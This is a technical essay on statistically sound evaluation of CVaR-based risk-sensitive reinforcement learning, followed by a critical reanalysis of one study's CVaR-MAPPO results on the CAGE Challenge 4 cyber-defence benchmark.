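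When tails are moderate and the sample is decent, bootstrap intervals contain the true value only slightly less often than they should. In *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall* (2018), which studies financial time series, 90% intervals contained the true value 84% to 86% of the time at α = 0.05 with 500 observations. The gap is much larger with heavy tails. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) used the bootstrap on an event with a probability of around one in 100,000. The bootstrap worked well for light tails, but for heavy tails the intervals missed the true value far too often with fewer than ten million observations.

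In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) fit a curve to the tail because the most extreme outcomes may not have occurred yet.

### Counting rare catastrophes

For a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, the failure rate is easier to interpret than CVaR. If the true failure rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is about 5%. So after n episodes without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 100 episodes without a failure give an upper limit of 3%, and 3,000 give a limit of 0.1%.

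The rule also gives an upper limit on CVaR. Each HalfCheetah policy trained with OQ-SAC had zero cost in all 100 evaluation episodes, so fewer than 3% of its episodes should have any cost. If 3% of episodes had the maximum cost of 1,000, CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 1,000 × 0.03/0.1 = 300. This is very unlikely, because the robot would have to exceed the speed limit at every step of those episodes. But showing that CVaR is at most 25 without that assumption would take 1,200 episodes, all with zero cost.

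Showing that one policy fails less often than another is more expensive. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of episodes per policy needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

| Fall in the failure rate | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| From 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| From 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |
| From 0.2% to 0.1% | about 23,500 |

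In all three rows, the safer policy fails half as often as the other. If the failure rates are 2% and 1% and each policy runs for only 100 episodes, the expected numbers of failures are two and one. The safer policy would then show at least as many failures as the other in about two out of five comparisons.

Adding episodes until the difference becomes significant makes a false alarm more likely. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance rises to about 14%. Researchers who want to stop early can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value. These intervals are somewhat wider than an ordinary one at any fixed sample size. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to decision problems like those in reinforcement learning.

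### Making the rare event common in the test

A simulator can often produce a hazard on demand, so researchers can study rare failures with far fewer episodes. Suppose a floor is icy in 0.1% of episodes, and a robot falls in 10% of those and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.01%, so observing 100 falls would take about a million ordinary episodes. If the researcher makes the floor icy every time, 1,000 episodes are enough. Multiplying the observed rate by 0.001 then estimates the overall failure rate, with a relative standard error of about 10%.

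This works only if the researcher knows how often the hazard occurs naturally. If ice is twice as common as assumed, the estimate is half what it should be, and simulating more episodes won't reveal the mistake. The experiments in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* suggest that such errors matter most when the inputs have heavy tails. A test on ice also can't measure falls with other causes, so ordinary episodes are still necessary.

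Adversarial testing searches for the conditions under which a policy does worst. Finding a failure this way proves that it is possible but does not show how often it happens, and averaging the worst cases from a search does not give CVaR under natural conditions. Cases found by attacking policy A tend to make A look worse than policy B, so a fairer comparison attacks each policy separately with the same search budget.

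A simple stress test can change the conditions without any search. In network defence, for example, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) varies whether a simulated attacker or the defending agent moves first. In one setting, the order alternates, so the attacker sometimes acts twice before the defender can respond.

### More episodes do not replace more seeds

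A claim about worst episodes is usually about a training method. Evaluating one trained policy, even for 10,000 episodes, does not show how a policy trained by the same method from another seed would perform.

Suppose the true CVaR of finished policies varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 30, and evaluating a policy on 100 episodes adds a standard error of 20.

| Seeds | Evaluation episodes per policy | Standard error of the average CVaR |
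|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 21 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 17 |
| 30 | 100 | 7 |

Real differences between seeds can be much larger. SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR of 597 on HalfCheetah is an average over three seeds with a standard deviation of 425. The standard error of that average is about 300, and longer evaluation would hardly reduce it.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, recommend statistical tests that treat each training run as one observation. Their permutation test compares two methods by pooling the runs, splitting them at random into two groups many times, and checking how often these groups differ by at least as much as the original two. Three runs per method allow only 20 splits, so a two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 10%, however large the difference. Four runs per method lower the minimum to about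 3%. Chan and colleagues compute error bars by bootstrapping whole runs, and correct for the number of comparisons when testing many pairs of methods.

CVaR has two uses that are easy to confuse. Risk across runs is the average final performance of the worst training runs. Risk across rollouts, the subject here, is the average performance in the worst episodes of one finished policy. Suppose nine out of ten runs produce a policy with zero cost in every episode, and the tenth produces one with a cost of 100 in every episode. At α = 0.1, averaging the ten policies' CVaRs gives 10, while pooling all their episodes gives a CVaR of 100. The first figure is the tail risk averaged over the finished policies, and the second is the risk to somebody who trains once and uses the resulting policy.

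Tetteh and Fleming average over runs, but they also call a method safe only if it passes on every seed. That standard is sensible for a fixed number of seeds, but it gets harder to meet as seeds are added. A method that passes on 90% of seeds has a 73% chance of meeting it with three seeds and a 35% chance with ten, so the share of seeds that pass is easier to compare between papers.

The number of seeds used in 2025 and 2026 studies varies widely, from one in each of Tetteh and Fleming's constraint experiments to 30 in Tangri and Calliess's work. Bates and colleagues trained 25 independent runs for each setting and evaluated each final policy on 1,000 episodes at α = 0.05, which leaves 50 episodes in the tail. Their whole project took about 1,478 processor days, so this standard requires a lot of computation even though their simulated networks are small.

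### Why training episodes give the wrong answer

Computing CVaR from a training run's log of episode costs requires no extra episodes, but the log mixes episodes from many policies, from the untrained one at the start to the final one.

Suppose a policy receives a penalty of 100 in each of its first 40 training episodes and 5 in each episode after that. Over 200 episodes, the worst 10% are 20 of the first 40, so CVaR is 100. It would still be 100 if the later penalty were 50 or 0. Two methods that start from the same untrained policy will therefore have similar CVaRs over training, regardless of what they learn.

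The pooled figure also changes with the length of the run. If training continues to 2,000 episodes and the policy stays the same after episode 40, the worst 10% are 200 episodes, only 40 of which are early ones, and CVaR drops to 24.

Using only the last part of the log is better but still flawed. The policy keeps changing within that window, and training usually adds random actions for exploration. The window may also be too small, like the ten-episode window that sets Tetteh and Fleming's tail-driven penalty.

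To fix this, the program saves the policy's weights at chosen points, called checkpoints, and runs each saved policy on new episodes with learning switched off. If ten checkpoints have the same true CVaR and a researcher picks the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be too low by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or 0.67m with 100 episodes at α = 0.1. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a second evaluation on another set of new episodes.

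### A protocol

A test along the following lines would cost more than most published ones, chiefly because of the seeds.

1. Before training, choose the main α, the smallest improvement worth having, the checkpoints and the number of seeds.
2. Train the CVaR method alongside the same program with α = 1, which optimises the mean. Give both the same starting weights, number of episodes, batch size and number of tuning attempts.
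3. Save each policy before training and then at doubling intervals, for instance after 50, 100, 200 and 400 episodes, continuing well past the horizon of interest.
4. Run every saved policy on at least 1,000 fresh episodes, with the same starting conditions for both methods.
5. Plot CVaR against training episodes, with a separate line for each seed, at several values of α.
6. Plot the mean return and the rate of actual harm on the same axis of training episodes.
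7. Include a policy that acts at random and one that does nothing.

The training counted in step 2 has to include any episodes used beforehand to train a risk-neutral policy or fit a critic. Equal tuning means giving each method the same number of attempts, because settings that suit the mean may not suit CVaR. The report should also state the batch size and how many episodes had a non-zero factor in each update. If that number is zero for most of the run, training had little chance to improve the tail.

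Comparing the trained policies with untrained and random ones shows whether they have learned anything yet. If the CVaR method, the mean method and the untrained policy all have the same tail after 200 episodes, the experiment has shown only that 200 episodes are too few for either method, and it can't be used to compare their objectives. Including a policy that does nothing and checking that return hasn't fallen both help to avoid mistaking inactivity for safety.

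Testing at several values of α shows whether an improvement exists at only one of them. The number of evaluation episodes limits how small α can be. A tail of 50 episodes gives a standard error of about 0.2m, and a tail that size requires 1,000 episodes at α = 0.05 or 5,000 at α = 0.01. Researchers should also state whether the policy samples its actions at random during evaluation. Tetteh and Fleming use the policy's average action, which removes exploration noise, so their results apply to a robot that also uses the average action once deployed.

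The harm rate in step 6 should come from the events, not the reward. In the simulators that Bates and colleagues use, an attacker can take over a computer and the defender can restore it within the same step. The reward depends only on the state at the end of the step, so it doesn't reflect the break-in. Their score is the larger of the number of compromised computers during the step and the number at the end. If three are compromised during the step and two at the end, the score is 3. Because the score doesn't depend on the reward, they can also use it to compare agents trained on different rewards.

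Checkpoints also reveal instability. Chan and colleagues measure drawdown, the fall in performance from the best level so far, and apply CVaR to the drawdowns to find the worst collapses. A final score alone would not show that a run had a good tail after 300 episodes and lost it by 400.

### What each conclusion requires

A researcher can claim that CVaR training worked only if its policies have a lower tail cost than mean-trained policies at the same checkpoint, and the difference is larger than variation between seeds can explain. The return has to stay comparable, and the harm rate should not rise. Beating the untrained policy isn't enough, because mean training often improves the tail too. If the two programs differ in anything besides α, such as the exploration rule or the critic, that difference may have caused the improvement.

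A non-significant difference is not enough to show that CVaR training failed at a given horizon. Suppose CVaR is about 100 and an improvement of 20 would matter. If the 95% interval for the change runs from −35 to +28, the test was too small, because the interval includes both a large improvement and serious harm. An interval from −8 to +6 rules out an improvement of 20. With the variation in the table of seeds above and 100 evaluation episodes per policy, an interval of ±20 requires about 25 seeds per method. Few experiments that report no effect use that many. Anyone making the claim should also report the full horizon, including the number of episodes, updates and episodes per update, because the same 200 episodes can contain 19 useful tail episodes or none.

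A claim that CVaR training fails in general needs evidence that longer training doesn't help. The learning curves should stay flat far beyond the original training length, across several batch sizes and with reasonable tuning. The test also has to include methods such as CeSoR, Return Capping or quantile gradients before it counts against CVaR as an objective, because the standard gradient can get stuck where a better method succeeds, as it did in the Guarded Maze.

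A claim that a method fails to improve the worst episodes also needs evidence that improvement was possible. One way to show this is with a policy, written by hand or trained by another method, that has a lower CVaR and a similar return. Without such a policy, the task itself may be what prevents improvement. The same code should also succeed on a small problem with a known safe solution, since a programming error can produce flat learning curves too. Even then, the conclusion applies only to tasks similar to those tested, unless it is backed by a proof, such as the proof that the standard CVaR gradient is zero at a tail barrier.

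## A case examined: CVaR reweighting after 100 training episodes

Silva reports the kind of failure such a protocol would test. After 100 training episodes, a program that learned only from its worst episodes defended a simulated network worse than an ordinary program did. Silva concludes that CVaR reweighting alone is "insufficient at this horizon", because the program had not yet accumulated the varied episodes that the method needs. Several other explanations fit the figures, most of them better than Silva's.

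### Five defenders and one attacker

The task and its rules come from TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public cyber defence contest. (TTCP is a defence research partnership between five countries.) Five agents each guard part of a simulated military network for 500 steps. An attacker starts in a contractor's undefended network and tries to spread. Simulated staff use the machines, and the defenders lose points when staff cannot work or reach a service, or when the attacker disrupts a machine. The penalty for a single failure is up to 10 points, and is highest in the zone that matters most to the current mission. Because the defenders can only lose points, the best possible return is zero.

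The defenders cannot see which machines the attacker controls. They see alerts, some of them false, and can inspect a machine, delete malicious programs, set up a decoy or block traffic. Their strongest action is Restore, which returns a machine to a clean state but takes five steps, and staff cannot use the machine during that time.

### The weighting rule

Silva's ordinary learner is MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. Each defender acts on its own observations, but a single critic receives all five sets of observations during training. For every action, the program computes an advantage, which estimates how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted.

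CVaR-MAPPO multiplies each advantage by a weight that depends on the whole episode. For a batch of M episodes, let

k = αM, rounded down, but at least 1.

The k episodes with the worst returns get a weight of 1/k and the rest get 0. The tail fraction α is 0.1.

Silva gives a batch size of eight for the study's main method but none for CVaR-MAPPO. If the same size applied, αM would be 0.8 and k would be 1, so each update would use only the worst of eight episodes. A run of 100 episodes has 12 complete batches, with four episodes left over, so CVaR-MAPPO would have learned its behaviour from 12 episodes, one per round of updates. Ordinary MAPPO with the same batch size would use all 200 episodes of a 200-episode run, about 17 times as many.

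### The reported results

Silva calls an episode catastrophic if its average alert level exceeds 8, and takes this to indicate a coordinated compromise of several machines. The table shows the most relevant rows. Sleep is a policy that does nothing, and Random picks any valid action. MAPPO-MLP is ordinary MAPPO with a plain neural network, while MAPPO-GNN uses a network that represents the machines as a graph. C-MAPPO-GAT also uses a graph, but it has limits on the number of Restores, unjustified Restores and firewall changes per episode.

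| Policy | Episodes | Seeds | Mean return | CVaR (α = 0.1) | Catastrophic episodes | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 140 | 3 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% | 0 |
| Random | 140 | 3 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 10.7% | 426 |
| CVaR-MAPPO | 100 | 1 | −5,131 | −6,509 | 9.0% | 430 |
| MAPPO-GNN | 100 | 1 | −4,387 | −6,108 | 1.0% | 406 |
| MAPPO-MLP | 200 | 1 | −3,937 | −6,226 | 1.5% | 316 |
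| C-MAPPO-GAT | 600 | 3 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0% | 15.5 |

### CVaR-MAPPO had hardly learned anything

CVaR-MAPPO is almost indistinguishable from Random. Its mean return is 18 points higher and it sends about four more Restores per episode. Its CVaR is 228 points higher, but with samples of this size that difference has a standard error of about 210. This estimate assumes that returns are roughly normal, in which case the gap between mean and CVaR implies a standard deviation of 800 to 900 points per episode.

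CVaR-MAPPO's CVaR is 283 points worse than that of MAPPO-MLP, which uses ordinary training, but the same calculation gives this difference a standard error of about 230. CVaR-MAPPO's mean return is 1,194 points lower, about ten standard errors. So there is good evidence that this CVaR-MAPPO run had a lower average return than the MAPPO-MLP run, but little evidence that its CVaR was worse.

None of these policies was close to competent. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the same benchmark and measured a return of −6,593 for doing nothing, close to Silva's figure for Sleep. The two released defenders that other researchers use for comparison scored about −191 and −131. When Rice and colleagues retrained the weaker one from scratch, its average return over four seeds was −2,211 after 500 episodes and −458 after 2,000. Only one of the three runs they continued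 to 10,000 episodes matched the released version. Their learner differs from MAPPO, so these figures don't show how fast CVaR-MAPPO would improve, but they suggest that most of the learning on this task happens well after episode 100.

Short training alone does not explain the result. MAPPO-GNN also had one run of 100 episodes, and its mean return was 762 points better than Random's, so ordinary MAPPO can learn something in that time. The type of network seems unlikely to account for the difference, because at 200 episodes per run the plain network and a graph network had nearly the same mean return. A simpler explanation is that CVaR-MAPPO learned from far fewer episodes, 12 against 96 if both methods used batches of eight.

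The discarded episodes may even have hindered learning. MAPPO's training objective includes a small bonus for randomness in the choice of actions. In the printed formulas, the episode weight multiplies only the advantage, so this bonus would still apply to all eight episodes. Seven of them would then push the policy towards random behaviour without giving any information about which actions work.

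### Nine catastrophes in 100 episodes

The catastrophe rates correspond to 9 of 100 episodes for CVaR-MAPPO, 3 of 200 for MAPPO-MLP and 15 of 140 for Random. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two groups with the same underlying rate would produce a split at least as unlikely as the observed one.

| Comparison with CVaR-MAPPO's 9 of 100 | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| MAPPO-MLP, 3 of 200 | 0.003 |
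| MAPPO-GNN, 1 of 100 | 0.02 |
| Random, 15 of 140 | 0.83 |

Taken at face value, the results show that CVaR-MAPPO had more catastrophes than either ordinary learner and about as many as Random. The 95% interval for the comparison with Random runs from about 9 percentage points fewer catastrophes to 6 points more, so the two could still differ.

The test assumes that episodes are independent, but episodes from a single training run may not be. Neighbouring episodes come from nearly the same policy, so a bad phase of training can produce several catastrophes in a row. If outcomes came in groups of four, the comparison with MAPPO-MLP would carry about as much information as 2 of 25 against 1 of 50, for which p is 0.26. Such positive dependence makes the small p-values too small. It also widens the interval around the comparison with Random, which makes that comparison even weaker evidence about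 whether the two rates are equal.

Each method was trained with only one seed, so a claim about the methods rather than these two runs would need more seeds. Results on this task can vary widely between seeds. In the retraining by Rice and colleagues, the four returns after 500 episodes ranged from −1,540 to −2,865, a spread of 1,325 points. That is larger than the gap in mean return between CVaR-MAPPO and MAPPO-MLP.

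Even the ranking of ordinary methods varies between studies. Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, averaged five runs per method on this task and found that IPPO, in which every agent has its own critic, did slightly better than MAPPO. In Silva's results, the single MAPPO-MLP run did better than IPPO's average of −4,254 over three seeds. The two studies used different settings, so chance may not be the only reason their rankings differ.

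### Whether the figures include training episodes

Silva describes the episodes in the main table as evaluated episodes, but they may be the training episodes. For each method trained from scratch, the episode count equals the training length multiplied by the number of seeds. In the study's separate test of frozen policies on familiar network layouts, MAPPO with a graph attention network had a mean return of −3,548, compared with −3,979 in the main table. Training episodes would likely have a lower mean return because they include episodes from before the policy had learned much.

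The evidence is inconclusive. Longer runs of that method, with 300 episodes each, averaged −4,033. If the figures pool training episodes and the policy was still improving, the longer runs should have had a better average. The policy may have stopped improving early, or the different seeds may have hidden the improvement.

If the figures pool training episodes, they mix results from the finished policy with results from earlier ones. With batches of eight episodes, the first 16 episodes of each run would come from a policy with at most one round of updates, and could include many of CVaR-MAPPO's ten worst.

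Pooling would also make the unequal training lengths matter more, because half of MAPPO-MLP's episodes would come from a stage that CVaR-MAPPO never reached. If all three of MAPPO-MLP's catastrophes occurred in its first 100 episodes, the fair comparison is 9 of 100 for CVaR-MAPPO against 3 of 100 for MAPPO-MLP, and Fisher's test gives p = 0.13. If all three came later, the difference over the first 100 episodes is larger than the table suggests. If the figures instead come from fresh tests of the finished policies, MAPPO-MLP still had twice as much training.

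### Did the episodes vary too little?

A tail barrier probably did not stop the learning, because CVaR-MAPPO's returns varied. Its ten worst episodes averaged 1,378 points below its mean, and even Random, which never learns, had a gap of 1,588. Exact ties are also unlikely when returns are in the thousands.

Episodes also don't accumulate in the way the explanation suggests. The algorithm that Silva prints for the main method empties the batch after every update. If CVaR-MAPPO works the same way, each update chooses the worst of eight new episodes, so a longer run adds updates but doesn't give any of them more episodes to choose from.

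A weaker version of the explanation is plausible, because twelve tail episodes are very few and more training would provide more. But this is a general shortage of data, not a shortage of catastrophes. Catastrophes occurred in 9% of episodes, so a batch of eight would contain at least one about 53% of the time. The program might still have ignored it, because it ranks episodes by return, not alert level.

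### The effect of multiplying without subtracting VaR

The weighting rule multiplies advantages by a weight but never subtracts VaR, so it does not compute the correct CVaR gradient. This may have helped with batches of eight, because the standard estimator would have produced no update at α = 0.1.

The direction of each update depends on the critic. A critic that has learned from all the episodes predicts returns near the average, so actions in the worst episode tend to get negative advantages and become less likely. But early in training the critic has learned little. If its predictions start near zero while actual returns are in the negative thousands, nearly every action in the worst episode gets a negative advantage, including the useful ones, so the update doesn't separate useful actions from harmful ones.

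For some other methods, Silva also rescales the advantages in a batch so that they average zero. If the program did this within the worst episode alone, it would make the actions with above-average advantages in that episode more likely. Using the tail average as a baseline would have a similar effect, as described earlier. The paper does not specify such a step for CVaR-MAPPO, so the size of this problem is unknown. The incorrect weighting may have slowed learning, but the lack of data is enough to explain a policy that looks random.

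### Bad returns and catastrophes are different things

CVaR-MAPPO trains on the worst returns, but Silva defines catastrophe by alerts. The two measures rank some policies in opposite orders. Sleep had no catastrophes, although its mean return and CVaR are far worse than Random's. C-MAPPO-GAT also had none in 600 episodes, but its CVaR of −9,694 is worse than that of doing nothing.

One possible reason is that, under the contest's rules, an active defence could produce more alerts than no defence at all. TTCP lists a 75% chance of an alert when the attacker scans a machine quickly and 25% when it scans slowly, but no chance when it disrupts a machine it already controls. An uninterrupted attacker can therefore finish scanning and then disrupt machines without triggering alerts. A defender that keeps restoring machines may force the attacker to scan again, and a decoy also triggers an alert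 when the attacker touches it. No one has tested whether this explanation holds for Silva's catastrophe rates, but it would account for the result for Sleep.

Alerts are also weak evidence that a machine is compromised. Rice and colleagues marked each machine that had raised an alert since its last clean-up. The contest's standard attacker was present on marked machines 28.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for all defended machines. The marks also missed nearly half of the compromised cases. These figures cast doubt on whether a high alert level reliably indicates a catastrophe, but they do not measure the accuracy of Silva's threshold, because they come from a different defender and a different way of counting alerts.

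Silva credits C-MAPPO-GAT's constraints with removing catastrophes. This may be right, but Sleep had the same catastrophe rate without any training, and C-MAPPO-GAT restores only 15.5 machines per episode, so it could be avoiding catastrophes largely by doing little. A more active method can also keep the alert level low. Silva's IPPO variant with a memory of the attacker's behaviour restored machines 321 times per episode and had no catastrophes in 100 episodes.

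The return is also flawed, in that an episode can rank among the worst partly because the agents sent useless commands. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator discards any command sent to an agent that is still busy with an earlier one, but deducts one point for a discarded Restore anyway. The observations Silva gives the agents do not include whether an agent is busy. The high Restore counts suggest that many commands were wasted. A Restore takes five steps, so 426 completed Restores would occupy 2,130 of the 2,500 steps available to five agents, which is implausible for a policy that chooses randomly among many kinds of action. CVaR-MAPPO sent 113 more Restores per episode than MAPPO-MLP, so the penalty could explain about a tenth of the gap in their mean returns.

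A program that raised the CVaR of return might therefore leave the catastrophe rate unchanged, or even increase it. A test of whether CVaR training prevents compromise should use an objective based on the number of machines the attacker actually controls, which the simulator tracks even though the defenders can't observe it.

### The combined method and the longer runs

Silva's main method, ACD³-GAT, also includes a CVaR term, but the printed formula gives it the wrong sign. Write A for the ordinary advantage and w for the episode weight. Leaving out the terms for costs and other signals, the combined advantage is

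A − 0.1 × wA.

With a batch of eight, w is 1 for the worst episode and 0 for the others, so the worst episode is weighted by 0.9 and the others by 1. An advantage of −50 in the worst episode would enter the update as −45, so the program would discourage the corresponding action less. According to the accompanying text, the term is meant to emphasise the worst episodes, which would require a plus sign.

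The actual code may have the correct sign. Either way, the term changes the weight of one episode in eight by only 10%, and the method also uses cost penalties and a filter that replaces some actions. Neither ACD³-GAT's poor CVaR of −11,074 nor its low catastrophe rate of 0.3% is therefore evidence for or against CVaR training.

Silva also didn't test CVaR-MAPPO with longer training, as the 300-episode runs covered only three other methods. Those runs give little reason to expect that longer training alone would help. MAPPO with graph attention had catastrophes in 6.3% of episodes in the 300-episode runs, compared with 3.5% in the 200-episode runs, and ACD³-GAT's CVaR stayed almost the same.

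A small control experiment could separate the two most likely causes. A researcher could train ordinary MAPPO on one randomly chosen episode from each batch of eight, and compare it with CVaR-MAPPO over several seeds with the same network and training length. If both stayed close to Random, the problem would be the amount of data, and choosing the worst episodes would have made little difference. If only CVaR-MAPPO stayed close to Random, the weighting would be the cause. Rigoni and colleagues report about 30 hours per training run on a laptop processor, so five seeds of each method would take about 300 hours.
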